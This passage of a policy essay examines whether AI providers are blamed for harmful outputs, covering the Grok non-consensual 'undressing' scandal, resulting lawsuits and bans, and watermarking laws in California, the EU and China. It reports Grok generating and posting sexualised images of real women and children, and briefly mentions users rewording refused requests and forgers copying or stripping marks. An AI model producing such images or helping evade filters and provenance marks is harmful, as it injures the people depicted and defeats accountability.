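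The example assumes that blame rises evenly with each traced output, and public anger may not work that way. One fake that tens of millions of people see can do more damage to a company than hundreds that nobody notices. Suppose instead that each traced output has a 1% chance of becoming a national scandal, and that one scandal does nearly all the damage a provider will suffer. A, with 80 traced outputs, faces a 55% chance of at least one:

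1 − 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.55

Cutting its 80 traced outputs to 8 would lower its chance of a scandal to about 8%, a large reward. B is practically certain to have a scandal with either 8,000 traced outputs or 800, so the filter that saved it $72 million under the first assumption now saves it almost nothing. If blame works like this, compulsory marking mostly rewards providers that are already careful, and careless ones need another pressure, such as fines that grow with the number of harmful outputs.

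### How companies have actually behaved

OpenAI's handling of text matches the illustration closely. It held back its watermark while rivals were free not to mark their text, then turned it on by default only where the law also binds those rivals. But the recorded motives were the fear of losing users and the risk of false accusations. Neither the surveys nor the 2024 update mentions embarrassment over harmful text being traced to OpenAI. The episode is therefore good evidence that competition discourages marking, but it shows almost nothing about whether fear of blame does too.

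Other cases fit less well. Google put its watermark on Gemini's text by 2024, two years before the EU's duty took effect. OpenAI marked its pictures voluntarily, and ElevenLabs made its audio easier to trace after journalists and researchers had twice named it. These companies must have expected some benefit from marking, or less blame than the illustration assumes. Users may also mind marks on pictures less than marks on essays, because a marked essay can get them into trouble with a teacher or employer.

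Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view of the text market in *Position*. They observed that use of text watermarks remained limited despite technical progress, and argued that adoption depends on aligning the incentives of everyone involved. Their argument covers more than blame, and it fits OpenAI's survey, in which the users who would bear the consequences of a mark threatened to leave.

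The 2025 count of image generators can't settle the matter either. If the illustration is right, tools with weak filters will be the least likely to mark their images, but the study recorded marks and labels without testing what each tool would refuse. Sending the same harmful requests to all 50 tools would show whether the 31 without adequate watermarking also had the weakest safeguards. In a separate experiment to measure blame, researchers could show people the same harmful picture with and without a provider's name, tell some of them how good the provider's filters were, and ask how responsible the company was. If the description of the filters barely changed the answers, real blame would be closer to output-based than fault-based, and careful providers would have good reason to worry about their marks.

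## Grok, a named provider with weak safeguards

In the last days of December 2025, people on the social network X used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to digitally undress women in photographs. A user would send Grok a photograph of a woman with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture on X from its own account. xAI resembled the careless Provider B in the earlier example, except that nobody needed a watermark or a detector to see whose tool had made the pictures.

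People made many of these requests in public posts, so readers could often see which account had asked for a picture as well as which tool had made it. Microsoft's Content Credentials had identified only the company. Because the tool was known, the arguments that followed were about what the pictures showed and who was responsible for them.

### How many images

People had been using Grok to undress women since at least May 2025, but this use rose sharply at the end of the year. On 2 January 2026 Reuters reporters watched requests to Grok for ten minutes and counted 102 attempts to put women in bikinis. Another analysis, covering 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, found that Grok was making about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour, 84 times as many as the five largest deepfake websites combined.

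The most widely quoted estimate is 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. RAINN, an American organisation that campaigns against sexual violence, gave it to Minnesota lawmakers, and the state's lawyers later quoted it in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The estimate covers the period after X introduced a feature for editing a picture and posting it with one click. Researchers judged that about 65% of the images were photorealistic and sexualised, which implies a total of about 4.6 million:

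3 million ÷ 0.65 ≈ 4.6 million

They also estimated that 23,000 of the sexualised images showed children.

If Grok had kept up the hourly rate from early January for all 11 days, it would have made about 1.8 million images. The two estimates differ by less than a factor of two, which is fairly close given that they cover different days and may define a sexualised image differently. Neither estimate counts victims, because a photorealistic image may not show a real person, and the image alone doesn't show whether its subject consented. Even if only a tenth of the 3 million showed real people who had not consented, that would be 300,000 images.

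Wired reported that people were using Grok's own website and app to make material that was much more graphic than Grok's public replies on X. AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, recovered 800 pieces of this material and judged that almost 10% showed very young-looking people in sexual situations. Grok did not post this material on X from its own account, so it was harder for the public to find.

### What xAI changed and whom it blamed

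On 9 January xAI stopped Grok's account on X from posting images for users who did not pay for a subscription. But everyone could still alter photographs with X's "Edit image" feature or on Grok's website and app. The change did more to reduce the number of pictures that appeared under Grok's name than to stop people from making them.

Five days later Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made, "literally zero". The same day the company announced that X users could no longer use Grok to put real people in revealing clothing. CBS News found later in January that verified X users and users of the app still could. By 19 March xAI had limited Grok's image generator to paying subscribers on its website and app. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found such pictures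 still on the service. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited Reuters' finding that Grok made sexualised images even when users told it the subjects had not consented. The article does not give a date for Reuters' tests.

The company blamed its users. A spokesperson for X said that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. xAI says it forbids users to make sexualised images of people without their consent. According to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026), the company claims to have suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 for making child exploitation images. It also says that it sent 73,604 reports to the American clearing house for such material, and that these led to at least 244 arrests.

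In July xAI went further and sued a user over abuse images made with Grok. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) mocked the suit in its headline (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material) and noted that Musk had promoted the bikini trend himself. On 2 January he posted that he couldn't stop laughing at Grok's picture of a toaster in a bikini.

Users who asked for images of children deserve most of the blame for those images, but a simple filter could have caught a plain request like "put her in a bikini." The people who abused Microsoft's service had to steal keys and reword refused requests, while Grok's users mostly just had to ask. The Tow Center had already placed Grok at the permissive end of its tests in 2025.

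### Blocks and investigations

Three governments blocked Grok within weeks: Indonesia on 10 January, Malaysia on 11 January and the Philippines on 16 January. The Philippines restored access after five days, when xAI promised to remove certain tools. Malaysia did so after 12 days, when X announced new safety measures, and Indonesia after 22. A government that cared only about past outputs would have had no reason to restore access, since the images already existed. These governments responded to promises of better safeguards, even though reporters were still finding gaps in those safeguards.

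Other authorities began investigations that have taken much longer. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened its case on 12 January (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom is examining whether X assessed the risk of illegal content and took proportionate steps to prevent it. If X broke the rules, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to order internet providers to block the site.

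Ofcom's case is against X, not xAI. Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology regulation. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Britain's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, provides search, or produces pornography. Ofcom therefore can't investigate the standalone Grok service for making illegal images. It can pursue X over a bikini picture that Grok posted in public, but not xAI over a worse picture that somebody made privately in the app, even though both were known to come from xAI.

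Data protection law covers more, because it applies to any company that handles people's photographs. Britain's data protection regulator opened investigations into X and xAI on 3 February, and Ireland's opened one the same month. In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law.

The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January, as The Herald's *Elon Musk's Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026) reported. Like Ofcom, it is looking at whether X assessed and reduced the risks. French prosecutors, who were already investigating X, added sexual deepfakes to their inquiry and searched its Paris offices. They summoned Musk to a hearing in April, but he didn't attend. In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation, and 35 state attorneys general called on xAI to stop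 the production of sexual deepfakes.

Reports of these investigations mention no fine over the images. As of 14 October, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision, though it hoped to publish an update by the end of the year. The most visible financial consequence is that Musk's company SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from litigation over Grok and other matters, according to Minnesota's lawyers.

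### The private lawsuits

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on 15 January. She said users had made sexualised images from her photographs, including one taken when she was a child. She argues that Grok is a defective product. If a court treats Grok as a product, she would have to prove only that its design was unsafe, not that anyone at xAI was careless. Her lawyer also called xAI a public nuisance, a legal term for something that unreasonably interferes with the public's rights.

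A woman identified only as Jane Doe filed a *Class Action Complaint* (2026) in California eight days after St. Clair, on behalf of everyone in her position. The day after she posted a photograph of herself fully clothed, she found that Grok had turned it into a bikini picture and posted it on X. In March three Tennessee teenagers, two of them still minors, filed another *Class Action Complaint* (2026) over sexual images that a Grok user had made from their pictures. Two Arkansas families brought similar suits in July. Another proposed class action, described in Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, accuses xAI of training Grok on its own abusive outputs.

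Baltimore sued in March under consumer protection law. In Britain, the Labour MP Jess Asato sued for misuse of private information over fake sexualised images of her. By late July she was asking the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

These legal theories differ in how much a provider's safeguards would help it.

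| Theory | What the claimant must broadly show | Would good safeguards help the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The product was unsafe as designed, often because a safer design was available | Yes, because the safeguards are part of the design |
| Public nuisance | The provider unreasonably interfered with the public's rights | Probably, because they bear on what is unreasonable |
| Consumer protection | The provider treated consumers unfairly or misled them | Yes, if they work as advertised |
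| Misuse of private information (UK) | Somebody misused information the claimant could expect to keep private | Unclear, because the provider may argue that only the user misused it |
| Minnesota's ban | The tool made a realistic nude image of an identifiable person | No |

So far, courts have mostly ruled on where these cases should be heard and who may sue anonymously. xAI sued St. Clair in Texas, arguing that she had broken its terms of service by suing in New York, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026) reported in July that a New York judge had refused to pause the transfer of a suit, apparently St. Clair's, to Texas.

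The California plaintiffs have done better. Kim (2026) reports in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* that a federal judge there let the women keep their names secret because their fear of retaliation was reasonable. A California judge also refused to pause the class action or send it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The plaintiffs had argued that xAI could not show which terms each of them accepted. KQED reported that one joined in March 2009, when the terms did not bind users to later changes.

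### Immunity and free speech

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act gives websites broad immunity for what their users post. A court can't treat an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. The immunity doesn't cover content that the service itself helped to create.

xAI can argue that the user supplies both the photograph and the idea, and that Grok only carries out the instruction. The plaintiffs can answer that the user never made the bikini picture. Grok's model worked out every pixel of the altered body, and Grok's account then published the result. On the ordinary meaning of "create", the plaintiffs seem to have the better argument, and suing over the design of a product is another way around the immunity. But none of the rulings described here has decided the question.

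A free speech defence is hard for xAI to reconcile with a claim to immunity. The First Amendment may protect Grok's images if they are xAI's own expression, but xAI can then hardly say that somebody else provided them. If the images are the users' expression, xAI's claim to immunity is stronger but its free speech defence is weaker.

Minnesota faces the same problem in reverse. Its lawyers argue that Grok's image generator is a tool and not speech. They point out that xAI itself described the results as "images and videos that users create", and they quote an appeals court's remark about "tools meant to facilitate the communication and content of others". That remark comes from a 2019 decision granting a website immunity under Section 230, so the description that helps Minnesota against xAI's free speech claim could also help xAI against the women suing it. Minnesota's lawyers also cite a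 2025 Florida ruling that a chatbot app was a product open to a product liability claim, which supports St. Clair's approach.

### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota passed the strictest law in May 2026, by 197 votes to 1. It forbids companies to let people use "nudification" technology, which produces realistic images showing intimate parts of an identifiable person that the original picture did not show. It exempts software that requires substantial skill from a human creator (Davis and Pampuch, 2026, *Nudification technology*). A speaker on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) called the law "basically strict liability". A provider can owe up to $500,000 even if the person in the picture consented, and even if the provider tried to prevent the use.

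xAI calculated what that could mean for a company whose users made 100,000 such images:

100,000 × $500,000 = $50 billion

The law responded to abuse that began before Grok could generate images, which it first did in August 2024. Jessica Guistolise, one of the women who testified for the law, learned that June that a friend had made pornographic images of her and more than 80 other women. RAINN told lawmakers that sixteen "nudify" websites had received 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. Few people could name any of those sites, but Grok's pictures carried its name.

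xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It argued that the ban could cover shirtless men, swimwear and satire, such as a picture of two governors as sumo wrestlers. That objection has some force, because a law that ignores consent and intent will catch some harmless pictures. The US Justice Department supported xAI, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026).

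Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law on 31 July and again on 4 September. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes his remark that a company that really feared irreparable harm would have sued sooner. He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026), so xAI could still win.

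Ticong (2026) reports in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* that Grok had changed in Minnesota before the September ruling. Blaming a company for what its AI produces can therefore make it add safeguards, but a careful company whose filters still failed a thousand times could owe up to $500 million.

Victims must still show which tool made a picture before they can use such a law. RAINN told lawmakers that more than half of victims don't know who targeted them, so a provenance mark may be their only lead. Liability of up to $500,000 an image therefore gives providers a reason not to mark their images.

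### Origin or missing safeguards

The complaints against xAI start with Grok's output. Jane Doe's complaint describes Grok as a chatbot that "humiliates and sexually exploits women and girls". Nobody needed to prove that Grok made the picture, and her case rests instead on her allegation that xAI "took little to no action to ensure" that Grok would avoid such images. According to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*, she also contrasts xAI with Google and OpenAI, which she says remove sexual and abusive material from their training data.

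Jane Doe bases blame on fault, using competitors' safeguards to show what xAI could have done. Google and OpenAI could point to the same safeguards if somebody sued them. Asato's request for permanent safeguards and the British and European investigations also concern what xAI failed to do. Minnesota's law is the exception because it attaches liability to each output.

### A provider with better safeguards

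No regulator or court is known to have ruled on whether a provider with strong safeguards is liable for images made by people who got past them. Microsoft's lawsuit is the closest comparison, but Microsoft was the plaintiff, and nobody asked the judge whether its filters were good enough.

The Grok and Microsoft cases also differ in scale and publicity, as well as in safeguards. The people who misused Microsoft's tools made thousands of images through a hidden service, while Grok's users may have made millions, many of them in public on a network that Musk also owns. ElevenLabs had fairly weak safeguards but escaped any penalty over the Biden robocall, which suggests that scale and publicity matter too.

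Ofcom's treatment of X is better evidence because it involves one company and one regulator. Ofcom discovered that some accounts without verified ages could see pornography on X that should have been blocked. X fixed the problem immediately, and in October Ofcom stopped pursuing that part of its case, though it made no finding and may return to it. It kept investigating X's handling of illegal content, including the intimate images that had prompted the case.

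## What marking laws in California, the EU and China require

Grok's pictures could be traced to it without a marking law because it posted them from its own account. With most tools, a harmful file can be traced to the provider only if the provider marks its output, which California, the EU and China now require. California and China require a hidden mark that identifies the provider. The EU requires only a machine-readable sign that AI made or changed the content, but the methods most large companies have agreed to use tend to reveal their names as well.

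These laws penalise a provider for failing to mark its output. A provider that releases a harmful file with the correct mark breaks none of them, so the laws themselves don't hold providers responsible for harmful output. They also give almost no credit for good filters.

| | California | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark must show | Provider's name, system and version, time, unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the file | That AI generated or manipulated the content | That AI made the content, the provider's name or code, and a content number |
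| Content | Images, video and sound | Images, video, sound and text | Images, video, sound, text and virtual scenes |
| In force | 2 August 2026, rewritten 30 September 2026 | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems | 1 September 2025 |
| Penalty for not marking | $5,000 per violation, counted daily | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Set by other laws |
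| Free public detector | Required | Required by the code of practice, with an exception for text | Not required |

### Who must mark, and since when

California's legislature passed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024. *Assembly Bill No. 853* (California Legislature, 2025) postponed the start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. SB 1000 (CalMatters, 2026) rewrote the main duties about eight weeks after they took effect.

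California's original act covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. It now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California. That includes makers of text generators, but the marking duty applies only to images, video and sound. Systems designed mainly to help people with disabilities are exempt until 2029. The penalty for falsely claiming this exemption is $50,000 a day, ten times the penalty for not marking.

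SB 1000 also removed a duty to offer users a visible label. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 1000* (2026), quotes the bill's author explaining the change: visible labels imply that anything without one is authentic. That fairly describes how people misread missing marks, but hidden marks have the same problem once people rely on a detector.

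Article 50 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers that put a system on the EU market, wherever they are based. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act, shows that it also covers foreign providers whose output people use in the EU. The marking duty doesn't apply to AI that only assists with standard editing or leaves the meaning of the material largely unchanged. California similarly excludes minor changes such as cropping, resizing and adjusting colour.

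Late EU amendments deferred the marking duty for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The law firm Cooley says the amendments came into force on 27 July, six days before the duty did. The provisional agreement set the new date for existing systems at 2 December, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance consultancy. Many familiar image generators have therefore been under the duty for only a few days.

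China moved first with its *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, which the Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies issued in March 2025. The Measures apply to companies whose public-facing services are covered by earlier rules on algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, but not to companies that use a model only internally. They require a hidden record that identifies the provider and, for content that could mislead people, a visible label disclosing that AI made it. The label does not have to name the provider, so a Chinese equivalent of the racist Veo videos could carry the required label without showing millions of viewers the company's name.

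### Why the EU's optional name is hard to avoid

The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how providers can meet the Article 50 duty. Signatories must mark most images, video and sound with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Ordinary text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs no mark.

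The code only "encourages" signatories to record the company's name, the AI system's name and the time, but it requires them to sign the metadata. Its glossary describes a digital signature as a way to verify the provider's authenticity. In Content Credentials, the signing certificate contains the signer's name, so a company that left the optional fields empty could still be identified by anyone who opened the record. It might avoid this by having an outside marking firm sign, since the code allows signatories to use other companies' technology.

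Each signatory must also let people check whether content came from its own system, so a positive result from its detector usually identifies the provider even if the watermark contains no name.

By 2 February 2027 signatories must also make their detectors work together. They can adopt a common way of sending a file to the right detector, join a shared detector, or put a public "signpost" in each file showing which detector to use. With any of these, fact-checkers would not have to guess whose detector to try, as they did with the picture of Senator McConnell. A signpost would make an invisible watermark much easier to trace, and a forger could probably copy the signpost fairly easily, which may be why the code requires safeguards against misuse.

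*California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), published by the California Senate, includes a statement from the chairs of the group that wrote the EU code's rules for providers, describing them as "aligned" with California's. The marking methods do align, but the code allows a provider to leave the company-name field empty, which would break California's law. A provider that sells in both California and the EU will probably use the fuller Californian mark everywhere.

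The European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the provider section on 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list did not include xAI, ElevenLabs or the image generator Midjourney. A company that did not sign may still mark its output, as ElevenLabs does with its own watermark and detector. Article 50 still binds all three if they offer their tools in Europe.

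### Who can use the detectors

California requires providers to offer a free verification tool that accepts an uploaded file or a link, reports the provenance data it finds, and can be used by other software. A provider can direct people to someone else's tool instead. Providers can also restrict access to protect their systems or prevent malicious use, which would allow the daily limits that make forgers' work harder.

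It is less clear whether a provider can require visitors to sign in. The Californian act forbids making access depend on personal information beyond what is strictly necessary to comply. Google's and ElevenLabs' detectors both require an account. The companies could argue that accounts stop forgers from making unlimited attempts, but a privacy regulator might answer that limiting attempts per connection would do the same with less personal data.

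The EU code (Bontcheva et al.) puts more weight on access for professionals. It requires signatories to give regulators, the media, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups free use "without any restriction on the volume of requests". Independent researchers could then measure false-positive rates, which Google does not publish for its public site. Signatories can limit public access to text detection while the results remain less reliable, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

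Users must also be able to download a signed copy of a result, with the time and a hash of the file. The Intercept had no such record when Gemini changed its answer about the White House photograph. A signed copy would have preserved the original answer, though it couldn't have shown whether that answer was right.

### Platforms that carry the files

Sora's Content Credentials were of little use to people on social media because all eight platforms in The Washington Post's test removed them. From 1 January 2027, California will forbid large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data, as far as that is technically feasible. GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) reproduces the final rules, which apply to social networks, search engines, file-sharing services and mass messaging platforms with more than two million monthly users. These platforms must also look for provenance data, clearly tell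 users when it identifies content as AI-generated, and name the AI system.

This could change whom the public blames more than any rule for providers. Until now, most people on social media could identify a tool only from its logo. From January, the system's name should be available beside a post if the metadata has survived, even if someone has removed the logo. Careful providers will probably be named more often, while files that were never marked will still show nothing.

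The platforms have to act only on data that follows widely adopted technical standards. Content Credentials clearly qualify. A proprietary watermark such as SynthID may not, in which case a platform could ignore it and still comply.

China's rules also cover files without metadata. If a file's metadata identifies it as AI-generated, the platform must label it. If the metadata is missing, the platform labels the file as possibly AI-generated when the user declares that it is, and as suspected AI-generated when the platform finds other traces. The platform also adds its own name or code to the metadata, which identifies a company that spread the file as well as the one that made it. Such metadata would have made TikTok's part in spreading the Veo videos easier to see.

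The EU code only encourages signatories that run platforms or search engines to preserve metadata. It does require signatories to make their best efforts not to remove metadata when someone puts a marked file into their AI tools.

### Open models and licensees

Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can often disable the marking software. None of the three laws can do much about this directly, so each relies on the companies around that person.

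From January 2027, California will prohibit sites that host AI models from knowingly offering a generative AI system that doesn't add the required disclosures. A model that marks its output by default would probably comply, even if a user could delete the marking code. The penalty clause counts each day as a separate violation for providers, large platforms and camera makers, but it doesn't mention hosting sites. A site could therefore argue that offering one noncompliant model for a year is a single $5,000 violation.

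The act used to be stricter for businesses that license a model. The old text, quoted in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, required the provider to include the marking duty in the contract and to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee had disabled marking. Under SB 1000, the provider has 72 hours to either end the licensee's permission or send a warning. A licensee that gets a warning has 96 hours to restore the marks or stop using the system, and to report what it did. If the licensee neither restores the marks nor stops using the system, the provider must tell the state's attorney general.

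Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that providers have no duty to monitor their licensees. This gives providers a limited safe harbour, because a provider that doesn't know a licensee's marks are missing has broken no rule. It also gives providers a reason not to check, and a file from a licensee that has disabled marking won't lead anyone back to the provider that might have noticed.

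The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its other requirements but not from Article 50. The marking duty falls on providers of AI systems, so a company that publishes only a model may leave marking to whoever builds a product from it. The code encourages but does not require model makers to build in the watermark. If a business removes the marks and offers the product under its own name, it becomes a provider with its own duty to mark.

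China's Measures have no special rule for open models or licensees. Whoever runs a service offered to the public must mark its output, whichever model the service uses. This is easy to apply to a company with a Chinese app, but it does little about an individual who runs a model at home and posts the results.

### Bans on stripping and forging

Of the three, only China's rules directly forbid ordinary people from interfering with marks. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a required label, or provide tools or services that help others do so. This would plausibly cover the sites that erased Sora's logo for propagandists, and a page that put the logo on real footage to discredit the footage. Because the ban is limited to malicious acts, it is less clear whether it covers an advertiser who removes a mark only to get a clean picture.

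Chinese law lets users, including that advertiser, ask for a file without the visible label. The provider may supply it once their agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling it, and must then keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. OpenAI also let Sora Pro subscribers have videos without the visible mark, but no law required it to keep such a record.

California prohibits large platforms from stripping provenance marks, but the ban doesn't cover a person who takes a screenshot or runs a removal program. The state's rules for AI providers don't prohibit others from forging the providers' marks. Its clearest protection against forgery is in AB 2713, which requires platforms that let people download provenance data to use a format that can't easily be attached to unrelated content.

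The senator who introduced SB 1000 cited spoofing attacks as a reason for revising the law, and the act now requires marks that are extraordinarily difficult to "remove or tamper with". That wording fits attacks on an existing mark better than copying a mark onto a new picture, which leaves the original untouched. Other American laws may apply to the forger. Putting a company's name on a file it never made is a more conventional false designation of origin than the accurate metadata in Microsoft's lawsuit. The COPIED Act, a bill first introduced in the US Senate in 2024, would also prohibit removing or tampering with provenance information in order to deceive.

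The EU relies mainly on contracts to protect the marks. Signatories to the code must have terms of use that ban intentionally removing or tampering with metadata, with exceptions for purposes such as security research. Providers of open-source systems need only mention this as good practice. A user who breaks the ban might lose an account, but only if the provider discovers the breach. The code also bars signatories from selling or promoting software whose purpose is to get around the marks.

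Bontcheva and colleagues treat forgery mainly as an engineering problem. Signatories must test their marks against copying and removal attacks, and measure whether their systems can detect marks altered to misrepresent a file's origin. The code sets no maximum success rate for forgers. Until agreed tests exist, companies can use their own, subject to review by the authorities. The results with Tripwire-WM show how much a test's outcome can depend on the tester's choice of prompts and attacker.

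Another rule could make it harder to recover from a successful forgery, because a signatory that replaces its detector must make sure the new one still recognises older marked content. This helps fact-checkers, but it would stop a company from retiring a watermark that forgers had learned to copy. The company could instead require a matching signed record for disputed files, though many genuine files will have lost their records.

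### What a missing mark costs

In the earlier illustration, Provider B's weak filters exposed it to $80 million of blame a year once its files were traceable. If B ignored California's law for a year and prosecutors counted one violation a day, it would owe:

$5,000 × 365 = $1,825,000

Staying anonymous would still save B more than $78 million. Prosecutors might argue that every unmarked picture is a separate violation, which would make the penalty much larger, but the clause on daily violations seems to imply a flat daily rate. It does not distinguish between a provider that released one unmarked file that day and one that released a million.

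The EU's fines are much larger for big companies. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives the ceiling as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage overtakes the fixed sum when turnover exceeds €500 million:

€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

A provider with €50 billion in turnover could face a fine of €1.5 billion. If B's turnover were below €500 million, its fine could not exceed €15 million, which is still less than the cost of the blame it would avoid. European authorities can also order a non-compliant product off the market, which is a stronger threat to B. China's Measures set no fines and refer to other laws. Under China's rules for generative AI services, regulators can suspend a service that refuses to correct violations.

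### Whether safeguards reduce the penalty

When authorities set a fine under Article 99 of the AI Act, they consider whether the company was negligent, what technical and organisational measures it had taken, and what it did to limit the harm. These factors concern the company's fault in breaching the marking duty. A company whose watermark failed after careful testing should pay a smaller fine than one that never tested its watermark.

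Filters can help indirectly, because authorities also consider the consequences of a breach. A thousand unmarked sexual images do more damage than a million unmarked harmless ones, so a provider whose filters had blocked the sexual images could reasonably ask for a smaller fine. If every harmful picture has a proper mark, Article 50 imposes no fine, but it doesn't protect the provider from liability under other laws.

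The European Commission tells signatories to the code that they can rely on its measures to demonstrate compliance, while other companies must justify their methods to each national authority. According to the Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they follow the code. This is weaker than a safe harbour, because the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The code covers marking and detection, so a signatory with excellent watermarks and poor filters could still get the full benefit of signing.

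A separate European rule comes closer to addressing the behaviour that caused the Grok scandal. The July amendments prohibit AI systems designed to generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, with a grace period that ended on 2 December. The maker of a general image tool with strong filters would have a good defence against the accusation of designing it for that purpose, so safeguards probably matter more under this rule than under Article 50.

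California's act lists no mitigating factors. Its main flexibility is the phrase "technically feasible", which helps a provider that couldn't have marked a file but is irrelevant to whether the provider could have refused to generate it.

China's Administrative Penalty Law normally spares a party that can prove it was not at fault, which helps careful companies. However, China's 2023 rules on generative AI make providers responsible as producers of online content, which is stricter than treating them as neutral toolmakers. The Guangzhou Internet Court still examined a provider's safeguards closely in a private suit. In February 2024 it held an AI image service liable for pictures of the superhero Ultraman, partly because the service lacked a complaints channel, warnings to users and conspicuous labels. The court treated marking as part of reasonable care.

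### Using the mark as evidence

None of the three marking laws prevents a victim, prosecutor or regulator from using a provider's mark as evidence against that provider. General rules of evidence apply. Under the EU's law on electronic signatures, a court can't reject a company's electronic seal merely because it is electronic. If the seal meets the stricter requirements for a "qualified" seal, the court presumes that the data are intact and came from the stated source. An ordinary Content Credentials certificate usually won't have that status, so the parties may have to argue about its reliability.

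In American courts, a company generally can't exclude its own statement as hearsay when an opponent offers it, and a record produced entirely by software may not be hearsay. The victim would still have to show that the mark was genuine, perhaps through an expert or the provider's verification tool. A provider that disputes the mark could search its logs and explain how somebody might have forged it.

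Proving that a provider's system made a picture doesn't prove the provider was at fault, but the details California requires could help either side argue that question. The hidden disclosure includes the system's version and the time the picture was made, so a victim's lawyer can ask which filters were running then. A provider with good records could show that it had tested those filters and that the user had evaded them. The unique identifier may lead to the user's account if the provider still has the relevant log. The EU code makes logging optional and creates no general commitment to keep users' prompts.

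If a provider strengthens its filters after an incident, a victim suing in American federal court generally can't use that change to prove that the old filters were negligent. This rule removes one reason for a company to leave a known gap open while a lawsuit is pending, although regulators and journalists can still infer that the old filters were inadequate.

### Proposals for a safe harbour

Texas has gone further towards rewarding safeguards. Its Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits certain intentional misuses of AI. A company has a defence if another person used its system in a prohibited way. It also has a defence if it discovered its own violation through testing, or through an internal review while substantially following a recognised risk framework such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute's guidance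 on generative AI covers testing before release and content provenance. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, so these defences don't protect a provider from a private suit under another law.

Other proposals cover private lawsuits. The RISE Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025, would protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their products, if the developers publish specified information about their models. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers a defence in injury and property cases if an approved private body had certified their safety practices. The same approach could apply to forged watermarks and fakes that get past a filter, though neither bill was designed for them. A provider would be protected from liability for a traced output if it marked its files, met a tested safeguard standard when it generated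 the output, and helped to identify the user.

Such a rule would give B a strong reason to improve. In the earlier illustration, the $5 million filter brought B exactly to the reasonable standard of one harmful output in 10,000. With marking compulsory, the filter cut B's output-based blame by $72 million, leaving $8 million for the remaining traced files. With a complete safe harbour, B would pay nothing for those files, so the filter would save the full $80 million.

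The best objection is that once B meets the standard, improving its filter further saves it nothing, whereas under output-based blame, by the same arithmetic, halving its remaining harmful outputs would save it another $4 million. Providers may therefore stop improving once they meet a fixed standard, so the standard would need to tighten as filters improve. Legislators could also reduce a compliant provider's damages rather than eliminate them, which would leave it some reason to do better.

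Victims' more basic complaint is that a safe harbour would remove the only defendant able to pay, since the person who typed the request may be anonymous, abroad or penniless. A provider can reply that it did everything the law required and shouldn't have to insure the public against every criminal. A compensation fund paid for by providers could address both concerns, though companies with good filters would object to paying the same as companies with bad ones.

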